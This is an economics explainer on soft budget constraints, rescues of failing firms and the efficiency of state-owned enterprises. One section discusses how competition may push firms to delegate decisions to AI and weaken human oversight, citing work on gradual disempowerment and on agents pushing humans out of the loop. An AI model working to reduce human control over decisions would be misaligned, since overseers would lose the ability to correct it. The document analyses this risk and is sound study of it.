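# Soft budget constraints and sectors shielded from selection by profit

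## What does it mean for an organisation to be shielded from selection by profit?

An organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to cover its losses and acts on that expectation. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term in lectures at Stockholm University in 1976 (Guriev, 2017, *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*). Kornai had the state firms of planned economies in mind, but *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) defines the term broadly enough to include market economies.

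Organisations other than state firms can also keep operating at costs that would close an ordinary firm. A family may accept a low return from its company, a charity may live partly on gifts, taxes may fund a hospital, and a tariff may protect a steelmaker. Any arrangement with this effect can be called "shelter" from selection by profit, the process by which firms that cannot earn the return their owners and lenders require shrink, close or change hands.

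### Selection by profit

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) is the classic statement of that process. Economists commonly assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian objected that nobody can know under uncertainty which action will bring the largest profit, and argued that economic theory doesn't need the assumption. In his account, whether firms act by calculation, imitation, habit or luck, those that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear. He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon all the traffic is on that road, and an observer who knows where the petrol is can predict this without knowing anything about the travellers. If the petrol moves to a different road, the traffic moves there too, even though no traveller has changed course.

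On this account, a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors. An inefficient firm is safe as long as its rivals are also inefficient. Its costs can stay the same for decades and then put it out of business because a competitor has found a cheaper method.

Long survival does not prove that an organisation with unusual costs is shielded from selection by profit, because it may have been lucky. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early winner's lead is gone. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. To show that something shelters the organisation, one has to find out who pays its costs.

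Selection by profit depends on demand as well as cost, so a producer with mediocre costs can survive if its buyers pay enough. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately, and found that technical efficiency and demand have separate effects on survival. More technically efficient producers tended to charge less, so earlier work that measured productivity by revenue had mixed the two effects and understated both.

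### Kornai's Hungarian firms

Selection by profit hardly operated among Hungarian state firms in the 1970s. Kornai and Matits (1984, *Acta Oeconomica*) used the balance sheets of every state-owned firm in the country from 1975 to 1980 to calculate each firm's "original" profit, meaning what it would have earned without state taxes, subsidies or exemptions. By that measure, 24 per cent of the 1,636 firms made a loss in 1980. After taxes and subsidies, 0.18 per cent did, or about three firms.

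The state took money from profitable firms as well as giving it to unprofitable ones. In industry, the correlation between a firm's profitability before and after this redistribution was close to zero in 1980. In state agriculture it was 0.73, which Kornai and Matits attribute partly to the cooperatives and household plots that dominated farming and did pursue profit.

Closure had little to do with losses. More than a fifth of the firms had a permanently negative original profit, yet only 6.5 per cent closed or merged in five years, and those that did had mostly been more profitable than the survivors. In light industry in 1978, firms about to disappear had an original profitability of 21.5 per cent, against 8.8 per cent for the survivors. The authorities had ended them by administrative decision. There was also no meaningful correlation between a firm's original profitability and its later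 investment.

Officials partly determined prices in Hungary, and Kornai and Matits decline to treat original profit as a true measure of efficiency. Some of the loss-makers may have been decently run firms with badly set prices, but the figures still show that profit did not determine which firms survived.

A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must shrink or close when its income does not cover its spending. Such a firm may borrow, but lenders eventually refuse it if it cannot repay. It may also pay taxes, but it cannot bargain over them. Kornai and Matits list four ways in which the constraint softens: subsidies, tax exemptions, loans whose terms the bank does not enforce, and official prices that rise with the firm's costs. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) treats softness as a matter of degree, with the constraint softer the more probable outside help seems. Softness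 therefore depends on what managers expect, and one year's accounts cannot show it. A firm that has never had a subsidy still has a soft constraint if its managers are confident that it would get one if it needed it.

Such expectations can change quickly. In *The Evolution of Financial Discipline under the Post-Socialist System*, Kornai compares the old Hungarian state to an insurer that covered every loss in full, so firms took little trouble to avoid losses. After the end of socialism, subsidies fell from 12 per cent of GDP to under 3 per cent. An average of 26 firms a year ceased activity between 1976 and 1982, while in 1992 there were 10,184 filings for liquidation. Filings overstate closures, since the courts announced only 2,227 proceedings that year, and Hungary had also just lost its markets in Comecon, the Soviet bloc's trade organisation. Even so, the difference is large enough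 to leave little doubt that the state had stopped covering every loss.

### The survival condition

One inequality covers the Hungarian firms, the family company and the charity alike. An organisation can carry on if

revenue − cost + support ≥ required return

The required return is the rate of return the owners insist on, multiplied by their capital in the business. Cost means every cost except that return. An ordinary company gets no support, and its owners insist on roughly what they could earn elsewhere. For an organisation with higher costs to survive, somebody has to change one of the other terms.

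One way to shield an organisation from selection by profit is to raise the price it receives. An import tariff, a licence or a regulated price schedule can do this, and so can customers who will pay more because they care who made the product. The buyers bear the cost.

A state agency, bank, donor or parent body (the supporting organisation) can shield an organisation from selection by profit by covering its shortfall with a subsidy, a gift, or credit on terms no ordinary lender would offer. Taxpayers, donors or the bank's owners bear the cost, and rivals may bear some of it too. In Guriev's model, state firms that count on a rescue can offer more for labour and capital, and private firms without that prospect have to match them, which Guriev calls a "bailout tax". The rescued firms can end up larger and more profitable than better-run competitors, so a healthy balance sheet is not reliable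 evidence of efficiency.

A lower required return can shield an organisation from selection by profit. A family that owns a firm may value control more than income. A nonprofit has no shareholders, because the law lets it earn a surplus but forbids it to pay that surplus to those who control it. The members of a cooperative may prefer steady jobs to dividends. In these cases, the owners or members bear the cost by forgoing income.

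Now compare a sheltered organisation with a rival that has the same output and capital and only just satisfies ordinary investors. Subtracting the rival's condition from the organisation's own gives the largest cost gap it can carry:

cost gap ≤ extra revenue + support + (market return − accepted return) × capital

Suppose a firm has sales of 100 and capital of 100, and the market return is 8 per cent. An ordinary rival of the same size must keep its costs to 92. If the firm's owner is content with 3 per cent, its costs can run to 97 and it can keep selling at the same price indefinitely. Then a new technique cuts the rivals' costs by 30, and competition lowers the price by the same amount.

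| | Ordinary rival, before | Patient owner, before | Ordinary rival, after | Patient owner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Cost | 92 | 97 | 62 | 97 |
| Support needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Left for the owners | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

More patience barely helps, because an owner who asks for no return at all still needs 27. An owner who accepts less than that is paying money in, which is a form of support. Forgone profit can therefore never cover a cost gap larger than the market return on the capital employed, which is 8 here. A business with heavy equipment has a higher limit. With capital of 300 for the same sales, it would be 24. For a service that consists mostly of people's work and uses capital of 25, the limit would be only 2, even though one would most expect somebody to want to keep the people in services like this.

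Support through taxes or prices has no such arithmetical limit. A treasury can cover the gap by sending 30 every year, and customers can cover it by paying 100 for what others sell at 70, for as long as they are willing. Tariffs protect a firm less completely than they seem to, though, because a domestic rival behind the same tariff can adopt the new technique and undercut a firm that hasn't.

### Why AI raises the question

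The fall of 30 in the example could come from any invention, but AI is of particular interest because it may lower the cost of making decisions as well as the cost of labour. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster choices about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Firms would then be under pressure to delegate authority to these systems, and those that kept strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. In the survival condition, oversight raises cost by the overseers' pay and lowers revenue through delay. The paper's larger concern, a loss of human influence over states and the economy, depends partly on this pressure to delegate.

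The claim is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure the penalty. Some formal models reach a similar conclusion. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a competing firm would lose by holding back from automating while its rivals went ahead, and the pressure to automate is strongest in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI. But the model assumes that all firms are alike. It leaves out owners who accept a profit of 3 per cent and firms supported by a donor, so it describes only firms that are not shielded from selection by profit.

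*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how AI could displace human workers. In the model, the human share can decline gradually where firms combine people and machines. But where an industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a further improvement in AI can eliminate all the human-only firms at once, when machine production becomes cheaper. A human-only firm may therefore look secure until shortly before it needs outside money to survive.

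There is a good objection to the claim that competition penalises oversight, which is that mistakes cost money too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, can take wrong actions with costly or irreversible results, and that checking the finished output does not reliably catch the errors. A firm that dismisses its overseers saves their pay and then has to live with the accidents. Competition punishes oversight only where the saving is larger than the losses that fall on the firm itself. (Losses that fall on strangers do not enter the firm's condition unless the law puts them there.)

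It is less clear how long this objection will hold. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that company boards stay essential while people are better than machines, or at least competitive with them, at some tasks, including monitoring, and that boards become less necessary as machines overtake people. That seems right as a point about efficiency, but it does not settle cases where the law requires a person. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners described human approval as the current default, and many expected looser supervision to replace it. The exception was a defence-surveillance project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do. When a rule binds every competitor, complying with it puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage.

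### Human-run and human-controlled

Oversight is about who makes the decisions, while most discussion of automation is about who does the work. An operation is human-run if people do most of the work, and human-controlled if people make the decisions that matter and can change its course. It can be either without the other. A courier company with thousands of riders is human-run but scarcely human-controlled if a program settles their routes, shifts and dismissals. A greenhouse with no pickers can still be human-controlled if its three owners choose what to grow, understand the machinery and can stop it.

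A payroll shows whether humans run an operation, but it is much harder to establish whether they control it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. Approving each decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. A person cannot approve every action of an agent that plans and acts through a long task. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. Having a manager sign hundreds of recommendations a day without time to understand them does not make an operation human-controlled, even if the manager is formally in charge.

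Human control may also depend on people continuing to do some of the work. Mitchell and colleagues revive what Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation: the more a system does, the more the operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least ready when needed. The evidence that this applies to AI agents is still early. If it does, an organisation that wants people in charge will have to have them do some tasks for practice, at a cost its rivals do not have.

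That cost could still be far smaller than the cost of staying human-run. Keeping people in most of the jobs opens a gap roughly in proportion to the wage bill. When machines become much cheaper, this gap reaches about 30 per 100 of sales, which is too large for even a patient owner to cover. Keeping people in control might mean paying a few competent staff and accepting slower decisions. If that comes to 3 or 4 per 100 of sales, the patient owner in the example could cover it from forgone profit alone, provided the slower decisions do not drive customers away.

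## Why do governments and banks keep rescuing organisations they said they would let fail?

An organisation whose cost gap is too large for a patient owner to cover needs outside money every year. Few governments or banks promise to provide it. More often they set strict terms, warn that they will let the organisation fail, and then pay when its money runs out.

Economists have two main explanations. In the first, the government or bank intends to let the organisation fail, but once it has put money in, a rescue looks better than a closure. In the second, politicians never wanted the closure, because the loss-making firm provides jobs for their supporters.

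### Motives and means

Kornai and colleagues list a wider set of motives. A lender may recover more of what it has already lent by lending more than by closing the organisation. Officials in a paternalistic state may feel responsible for the people who work there. Politicians may fear losing votes or provoking unrest if it closes, and governments may fear that its collapse will cause suppliers and creditors to fail too. Officials may want to hide that they backed a failure, and some are corrupt.

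A government can have several motives for a single rescue. LDK Solar was the biggest taxpayer in the Chinese prefecture of Xinyu, and in 2013 it had about 10,000 workers and debts of 2.8 billion dollars. According to ChinaTalk's *China's 'dying' companies*, the local government helped it get a loan of 327 million dollars from national banks even after nine consecutive quarters of losses. A banking insider described the negotiation as "a coordination meeting on paper, but coercive in reality".

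Governments and banks can end up rescuing failing organisations to hide a mistake, even if nobody cares about votes. In Guriev's model, an official oversees a state firm and earns a bonus if it succeeds. If the firm's first investment fails, closing or selling it would guarantee that the official loses the bonus. A second investment leaves some chance of earning it, and taxpayers provide the money, so the official invests again. The minister above may foresee all this and still offer the bonus, because it is the best available way to get the official to make an effort at the start. Guriev sees a similar mechanism in Japan, where banks renewed loans to failing companies to avoid writing them off.

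Threatening managers with dismissal may make this worse. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) describes a model by Aghion, Bolton and Fries in which regulators dismiss the managers of failing banks, so managers hide losses by continuing to lend to bad borrowers. If regulators let the managers stay, the managers exaggerate how much money their banks need.

A government in a market economy can use import barriers as well as the subsidies, tax favours and soft loans of Kornai's Hungary. In *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, a survey of more than a hundred studies of formerly socialist economies, Djankov and Murrell (2002) found that the main channel of support differed from country to country. In Romania and Bulgaria it was new credit from state banks. In Poland in 1993 it was unpaid taxes and social security contributions, in Russia tax exemptions from local governments,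 and in Kazakhstan direct subsidies from the central government. A country's subsidy budget can therefore look small while its banks or tax offices bear the losses. State banks were the main channel in five countries in the mid-1990s, and all five had had significant or severe banking crises by the end of the decade.

Cutting off one source of credit may lead firms to create another. In a model by Perotti that Maskin and Xu describe, a government tightens bank credit and firms respond by selling on credit to customers who cannot pay. Once enough firms hold worthless claims on one another, their managers expect the government to rescue them all, since it could hardly let them all fail. Even firms that could have reformed then prefer to wait for a rescue.

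### Why a rescue can look sensible at the time

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin published the best-known model of the problem in 1995. Its central point is that a funder can regret funding a project and still be right to put in more money now.

Suppose a government funds projects that each cost 1 to start. Managers know whether their project is good or poor, but the government cannot tell. A good project needs no more money and is worth 1.5. A poor one needs another 1 to finish, which the government discovers only after spending the first. With the second payment, the poor project is worth 1.7 in total, counting its financial return, its effect on other people and a benefit of 0.2 to its manager. If the government closes it instead, the government recovers 0.3 by selling what is left, and the manager loses 0.1 in reputation and trouble. In this version, the government cares about everyone's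 gains and losses, including the manager's.

| Poor project, after the first payment | Rescue | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Value still to come | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Further payment | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from this point on | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Gain counting the first payment | −0.3 | −0.8 |

When the government decides whether to rescue the project, the initial investment of 1 is already spent. Rescue brings 0.7 and closure brings 0.2, so the government chooses rescue, even though the project as a whole loses 0.3 and should never have been started.

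The managers can work this out too. A manager with a poor project gains 0.2 from a rescue and loses 0.1 from a closure, so submitting the project is worthwhile if the chance of rescue is above one third. A government that closed half of its failures would still attract every poor project. It would have to close at least two thirds to deter them, and each closure would look wasteful at the time.

Funding every applicant may still be better than funding none. Each good project gains 0.5 and each poor one loses 0.3, so the government breaks even when 37.5 per cent of projects are good. With an even mix, it gains an average of 0.1 per applicant. If it could commit to closing every failed project, managers would submit only good ones, and the gain would average 0.25 for each of the original applicants. When fewer than 37.5 per cent of projects are good, a government that cannot make this commitment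 does best to fund nothing, so good projects go unfunded too.

Even a sensible, honest funder can have this problem, because it can reconsider its decision to let an organisation fail, and the managers know that it will.

### Why several lenders are harder than one

Bankruptcy is more common in market economies, though lenders there are also tempted to lend more after a first loan goes wrong. Dewatripont and Maskin attribute the higher rate of bankruptcy to dispersed capital. The bank that made the first loan may have no more to lend, so the borrower has to persuade a second bank that knows less about the business.

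Maskin and Xu set out the mechanism for commercial banks that count only their own returns. Suppose a struggling project will pay 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the first bank can improve the odds by supervising the borrower. Raising the chance of success to p costs the bank 2p². A single bank with plenty of capital would choose a chance of 75 per cent, which gives an expected return of 2.25, or 1.125 after the cost of supervision. That is enough to justify a second payment of 1, but not to justify a plan to spend 2 from the start.

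If the second loan of 1 comes from a different bank, that bank cannot see how carefully the first has supervised, so it can ask only for a fixed share of whatever the project pays. The first bank then keeps less of the return from a success, so it supervises less carefully. If the new bank asks for half, the first bank supervises only enough to give the project a 37.5 per cent chance of success, and the new bank can expect to get back about 0.56 of the 1 it lends. No other share would bring it more, so it refuses to lend and the project ends. Managers who foresee this do not apply for the first loan.

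Poor coordination between lenders who hold different information can also commit them to stopping a failing project. In a model by Huang and Xu, two investors each have private information about how best to continue such a project, and each has reason to misreport it. Because they cannot reliably agree on the right plan, liquidation may be the better course.

Spreading credit across many lenders is less of a safeguard if one authority can put pressure on all of them, as the local government apparently did for LDK Solar. Private ownership of the banks is not a complete safeguard either. Djankov and Murrell cite Joseph Stiglitz's argument that an insolvent bank has a strong incentive to gamble on a doubtful borrower, because the bank is saved if the gamble succeeds and is no more insolvent than before if it fails.

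The evidence on whether decentralisation limits rescues is mixed. Qian and Roland argue that local governments competing for investors spend on roads and power supply, which leaves less for failing firms. Djankov and Murrell report that decentralisation seems to have limited soft budgets in China and Mongolia, but that it increased support for failing firms in Russia. Local officials may have less money than a central ministry, but they live closer to the workers who would lose their jobs.

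### Politicians who buy jobs

Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, start from waste that politicians could see. Governments kept Britain's inefficient coal mines open even though everybody knew which ones they were. Air France and Olympic Airways were notoriously overstaffed. A plant near Naples belonging to the Italian state steelmaker ILVA had a payroll but never produced anything. A theory in which funders are surprised by hidden information does not fit these cases well. Politicians wanted the waste because the people on the payroll supported them.

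In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a politician bargains with a firm's manager over L, the number of workers the firm employs beyond what it needs. These workers produce nothing and earn a wage w, so they cost wL. They are worth something to the politician, in votes or in industrial peace. The manager, who acts for the shareholders, will keep them if a subsidy t makes up the cost. If private owners hold a share α of the firm's profits and the treasury holds the rest, the net cost to the treasury is

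T = αt + (1 − α)wL

The treasury pays for surplus workers through a subsidy if the firm is wholly private (α = 1) and through lower profits if it is wholly public (α = 0). When the subsidy t just covers the surplus wages wL, the treasury pays wL in both cases. A politician who wants 1,000 unneeded jobs can therefore buy them from a private company as well as from a state one.

Yet privatisation usually does lead to job cuts. Shleifer and Vishny explain this by a "decency" constraint, meaning that politicians find it hard to justify giving public money to a firm that is visibly making a profit. A profitable private firm therefore sheds its surplus workers, because nobody can openly pay it to keep them. A loss-making firm can go on exchanging jobs for subsidies after privatisation. Lixing Li (2008), in *Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints*, describes a related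 hypothesis that privatisation will not end the soft constraint while the firm still has a duty to maintain employment.

The two explanations are easy to combine up to a point. Maskin and Xu note that a government which values jobs as well as profit has a stronger reason to rescue a failing project. But a politician who values the jobs enough has no commitment problem. If the poor project in the example brings votes worth another 0.4, its value rises to 2.1 against a cost of 2, and the politician would start it knowingly. Better information would prevent the mistake in Dewatripont and Maskin's account. In Shleifer and Vishny's, politicians would keep funding such projects even with it, unless they wanted something else or found the money harder to get.

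Evidence from incentive contracts favours the political account, at least for some state firms. If governments wanted efficiency and lacked only information, they would reward managers for cutting costs. Shleifer and Vishny observe that public firms hardly ever offer such rewards. Governments in French-speaking Africa that had signed incentive contracts often cancelled them when managers began to lay people off.

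### How firms behave when they expect a rescue

Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, looked for evidence of these motives in the accounts of Chinese enterprises. According to Djankov and Murrell, the sample covered 681 firms from 1980 to 1994. Li and Liang asked how much firms' losses came from employing workers who added nothing to output, investing at below-average returns, and paying bonuses above the regulated limits.

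Dismissing the surplus workers would have avoided 38 per cent of the losses, and excessive bonuses accounted for 39 per cent. Without the poor investments, the average firm's profit margin would have risen from −8.7 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Yet firms that made losses did not then cut back on any of the three. A firm that expected to pay for its own losses would surely have cut back on at least one.

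The figure for surplus labour is probably too high as a measure of waste. It reasonably counts political counsellors as adding nothing to output, but it also counts cleaners, whose work a factory needs. Li and Liang read the results as support for three theories at once: political influence (the surplus workers), lenders who lack information and cannot commit themselves (the poor investments), and control by insiders (the bonuses).

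Few researchers have measured how far managers expect to be rescued. Djankov and Murrell describe a survey in which managers of 249 firms in Mongolia's mass privatisation programme were asked what the government would do if a sudden fall in revenue threatened jobs. About 73 per cent expected no help, and about 14 per cent expected the government to cover at least half of the fall. Even where the central government still held a majority stake, only 31 per cent expected it to cover at least half.

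Other studies can measure softness only indirectly, through subsidies, unpaid taxes or bank loans. Djankov and Murrell pooled 31 statistical analyses from 11 studies of transition economies and found that firms with harder constraints improved more, as measured by sales growth or productivity. The pooled result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some individual estimates are large. In Russia, for example, labour productivity grew 6 per cent less among firms that received soft financing than among firms that did not.

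It is hard to read these correlations as effects of the constraint. Governments rescue firms that are doing badly, so rescued firms would perform poorly even if the rescues did no harm. The result held when Djankov and Murrell gave more weight to the studies that dealt best with this problem, but they say that no study had solved it. The average correlations are also tiny, at 0.027 in Eastern Europe and 0.065 in the former Soviet countries. Even the larger one accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences between otherwise similar firms. The correlations may be small partly because the studies measured managers' expectations crudely, but their size still suggests caution about treating the soft constraint as the main reason why some firms recovered and others did not.

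The evidence on jobs is clearer. Romanian firms that lost money year after year received about 50 per cent more bank credit, relative to revenue, than firms that had returned to profit, and they shed fewer workers. Coricelli and Djankov's *Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring*, which covers more than 4,000 Romanian firms between 1992 and 1995, found that harder constraints led firms to cut labour. Coricelli and Djankov argue that deeper restructuring needs outside finance, which a firm that has just lost its credit will struggle to find. Research on Czech, Hungarian and Polish firms cited by Djankov and Murrell similarly found that harder constraints made firms control their costs but did not help them raise revenue. Soft constraints had therefore been protecting jobs, which were among the first things firms cut when the constraints hardened.

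### Why rescued organisations innovate less

Over time, this kind of protection also harms innovation. Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu, in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998), argue that innovation depends on how an economy weeds out bad projects. Nobody knows at the start which new ideas will work, so the best method is to try many and stop most of them. A funder that cannot stop a project once it has begun cannot use this method.

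Suppose research costs 1, development costs 1, and a finished project brings in 2.5 on average. During the research stage, the innovator learns whether the project will be cheap or will need a further 1 to complete. A cheap project gains 0.5 and an expensive one loses 0.5. But once 2 has been spent on an expensive project, it is worth spending another 1 to get 2.5, so a state that controls all the finance will pay. The innovator knows this and enjoys running the project, so he or she keeps quiet about the extra cost. Several independent investors will not make the last payment, so the innovator gives up after the research stage, which saves the cost of development. *Innovation and financial constraints in centralised and decentralised economies* (Qian and Xu, 1992) calls the outcome under state finance "too-late-to-stop".

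A state that cannot stop projects later has to choose them more carefully at the start, with committees, expert reports and delays. This works tolerably well when the science is familiar, as in Maskin and Xu's example of the Soviet aerospace industry, whose engineers understood the relevant physics from the outset. It works badly when the science is new and the experts know little more than anyone else, as happened with Soviet computers. This argument implies that the gap between soft and hard systems is widest in the newest technologies.

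The argument applies more to invention than to adoption. A subsidised railway in a market economy can buy equipment that others have already tested, so it need not repeat their failed experiments. It may still be slow to buy, since a rescue removes much of the urgency.

### How long an unpromised rescue lasts

The reasoning that explains why a government pays when it said it would not also explains why it can stop. In the worked example, rescue is attractive only while the further payment stays below 1.5. A government with only 1 left to spend would also prefer closure if the same money could start a new project worth more than 1.5. Berglof and Roland, whose work Maskin and Xu survey, suggest that this is one reason why soft constraints are less common in rich market economies, where lenders have better uses for their money. The manager of a rescued firm has no contract that guarantees further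 payments when the calculation changes.

The sunk-cost argument explains long-term shelter poorly. It accounts for a second payment to a project that will eventually be worth something, but not for thirty annual payments to a mine that will never cover its costs. A supporting organisation that pays for that long must be getting something from each year's operation, such as jobs, votes or a service that people want, or its officials must be postponing an embarrassment. The political motive can last for decades, but only while the benefit to politicians exceeds the trouble of finding the money.

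A cheaper production method can upset that balance even if no one changes their mind. Shleifer and Vishny define surplus workers as those beyond what efficient production requires. If a new method lets rivals make the same output with half the staff, half the workers at a previously efficient firm become surplus, and the politician must pay a larger subsidy to keep jobs that previously needed none. Some governments would pay it, particularly if the workers were numerous and lived in one place, but their support for a small surplus is poor evidence that they would support a large one.

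Governments can announce an end to support without ending it. Between 1992 and 1994, Romania offered workers at large loss-making firms a year's wages to leave, but it kept giving the firms soft credit, and the programme failed. Djankov and Murrell conclude that privatisation was the main way governments made the end of support last. By one estimate they cite, privatisation cut the share of Mongolian firms with soft budget constraints from 78 to 23 per cent.

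Sometimes the supporting organisation runs out of money. Guriev notes that the Soviet budget deficit rose from nothing to 30 per cent of GDP in the country's last years, largely, he argues, because the government could not stop supporting defence, energy and agriculture. A government in that position may have to sell its firms quickly and cheaply, and low prices can make the sales unpopular and leave the new owners insecure. But organisations do not all lose support at the same time. Hu, Liu and colleagues found in *Distress in Deleveraging* (2022) that when Chinese local governments had to reduce their debts, state firms felt little of the distress because the governments shifted the burden to private firms, which had no comparable access to credit.

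## How wide is the efficiency gap of state-owned firms, and do they keep more workers?

State-owned enterprises are firms that sell goods or services and belong wholly or largely to a government. They often operate in the same industry as private firms, so researchers can compare the costs and returns of the two. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers measure.

### Three ways to measure the gap

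Revenue per worker is the easiest measure to obtain, because company accounts usually give both figures. But it depends on prices as well as efficiency. Suppose two bus companies each employ 100 drivers and carry a million passengers a year. One charges 5 a ride, while the other charges 3.50 because the city council that owns it wants cheap fares. Revenue per worker is 30 per cent lower at the council's company, although its drivers carry as many people. The measure also depends on how much work a firm contracts out. A company that pays a contractor to clean its buses has fewer employees for the same revenue.

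Comparing firms by physical output avoids the problem of prices. *What Happens When the State Is Bossing around Markets?* (Sanchez-Navarro, 2024) cites a 1977 comparison of two Australian airlines, in which the private one carried more passengers and more mail per employee than the state-owned one. Comparisons like this need two firms that sell nearly the same thing, and such pairs are rare.

Total factor productivity is output divided by a weighted total of all the inputs, usually labour, capital and materials. Unlike revenue per worker, it accounts for how much machinery a firm uses. However, researchers have to estimate the weights, and they usually know what a firm spent on materials but not the quantity it received. If managers overpay a friendly supplier, the overpayment can therefore look like technical inefficiency.

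Profit is the measure closest to the survival condition, since it shows how much return the owner is giving up. But a monopoly may earn good profits with poor methods, and state support can inflate a firm's reported profits, as in Guriev's model.

Social duties, sector and size distort all three measures. Governments often tell state firms to serve remote places or protect employment, without always compensating them for the expense. State firms are also unusually common in water, energy and transport, and tend to be larger and older than private ones, so a simple comparison of averages partly reflects these differences rather than ownership.

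### The gap in sixteen European countries

Sanchez-Navarro combined a World Bank database of state shareholdings with the accounts of about 2 million firms in 16 European countries, from 2011 to 2020. The study counts a firm as "state-linked" if a government holds at least 10 per cent of it, directly or through other companies, so many of these firms are mostly privately owned. The countries are mainly in southern, central and eastern Europe, and do not include France, Germany or the Nordic countries. Almost half of the state-linked firms are in Russia.

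State-linked firms had on average 14 per cent of the revenue in the sample and 15 per cent of the jobs, so their revenue per worker was only about 8 per cent lower than that of private firms. The gap is much wider between similar firms. Sanchez-Navarro compared firms in the same country, industry and year, using about 6.45 million yearly observations and adjusting for assets, age and stock-market listing. Revenue per worker was 32 per cent lower in state-linked firms. The two figures differ partly because state-linked firms tend to be large and well equipped, which raises their unadjusted revenue per worker. The second estimate also gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size.

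Profit margins were 6.3 percentage points lower in state-linked firms, and the return on assets was 5 points lower. All the gaps were widest where the state owned the whole firm.

| State's share of the firm | Revenue per worker, compared with private firms | Profit margin | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 24.9% | 17% lower | 2.8 points lower | 3.2 points lower |
| 25 to 49.9% | 20% lower | 3.3 points lower | 3.1 points lower |
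| 50 to 99.9% | 32% lower | 4.1 points lower | 4.2 points lower |
| 100% | 35% lower | 8.6 points lower | 6.1 points lower |

A margin 6.3 points lower means the owners forgo about 6 in profit on every 100 of sales. That is within the limit of 8 that the patient owner in the earlier example could cover by forgoing profit, though each firm's limit depends on its capital.

Sanchez-Navarro does not claim that state ownership causes the gap. The database gives each firm one ownership status for the whole decade, so it cannot show what happens to a firm when its owner changes. Governments may have taken over firms that were already weak, or kept those that nobody wanted to buy.

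Social duties are easier to account for. Earlier researchers had tried to separate commercial state firms from those with a public mission, but some did so by profitability, which partly assumes the answer. Sanchez-Navarro sorted industries by their economic character instead. Food, textiles and retailing count as competitive because many firms can enter, while water supply and electricity transmission count as natural monopolies because one supplier is cheaper than two. Two thirds of the state-linked firms were in competitive industries. Sanchez-Navarro expected a narrower efficiency gap there because firms in those industries are less likely to have a public mission.

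State-owned firms' profit margins were 7 percentage points lower than those of private firms in competitive industries, but only 2.3 points lower in natural monopolies. This may be because a monopoly can pass high costs on to its customers. It is hard to attribute the low profits of a state-owned hotel or textile mill to public duties. The pattern for revenue per worker is less certain. In one set of estimates, the gap is widest in natural monopolies, at 46 per cent. But when Sanchez-Navarro analysed each type of industry separately, the gap for wholly state-owned firms was 28 per cent in natural monopolies and 34 per cent in competitive industries.

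State-linked firms further from the government had more revenue per worker. Those separated from a ministry or council by a chain of companies with at least four links had over 60 per cent more than directly owned ones. Sanchez-Navarro suggests that distance protects managers from political interference. Governments may also put their more commercial businesses into holding companies and own the others directly, which would produce the same pattern.

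### A misread ratio

Sanchez-Navarro also concludes that state-linked firms carry more debt than private ones, and takes this as a possible sign of soft budget constraints. But the main evidence, a solvency ratio 5.5 points higher in state-linked firms, implies that they relied less on debt. The study defines this ratio as shareholders' funds divided by total assets, so a higher ratio means that creditors financed a smaller share of the assets.

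Other research supports the corrected reading. *The Financial Premium and Real Cost of Bureaucrats in Businesses* (Cusolito, Fattal-Jaef and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 89 countries by De Haas and colleagues, which found that state ownership is associated with lower debt except among the largest firms. State-linked firms in the European sample did have less cash and other short-term assets relative to bills due within a year, but that points to tight liquidity rather than heavy total debt.

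These firms can have soft budget constraints despite their low debt, because a government can put in capital and ask for little in return, which does not appear as bank lending. The low returns in the European data fit this explanation at least as well as they fit cheap credit.

### Where state firms are the better producers

Cusolito and colleagues looked for cheap finance more directly, in 24 European countries between 2010 and 2016. They treat debt and equity as the inputs with which a firm buys everything else:

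value added = A × F(debt, equity)

F combines the two kinds of finance, and A is the firm's technical efficiency. If finance went where it was most productive, an extra euro would add the same value at every firm in an industry. Cusolito and colleagues therefore infer that a firm obtains money too cheaply when an extra euro adds less value there than at its rivals.

They found that state-owned firms got subsidised debt and equity on average, but the discount was small. For firms not listed on a stock exchange, each percentage point of state ownership lowered the cost of finance by 0.01 per cent, so a wholly state-owned firm would pay about 1 per cent less than a private one. Listed state-owned firms paid more for finance than private firms. The estimated burden on the public in 2016 ranged from almost nothing to nearly 1 per cent of GDP, depending on the country.

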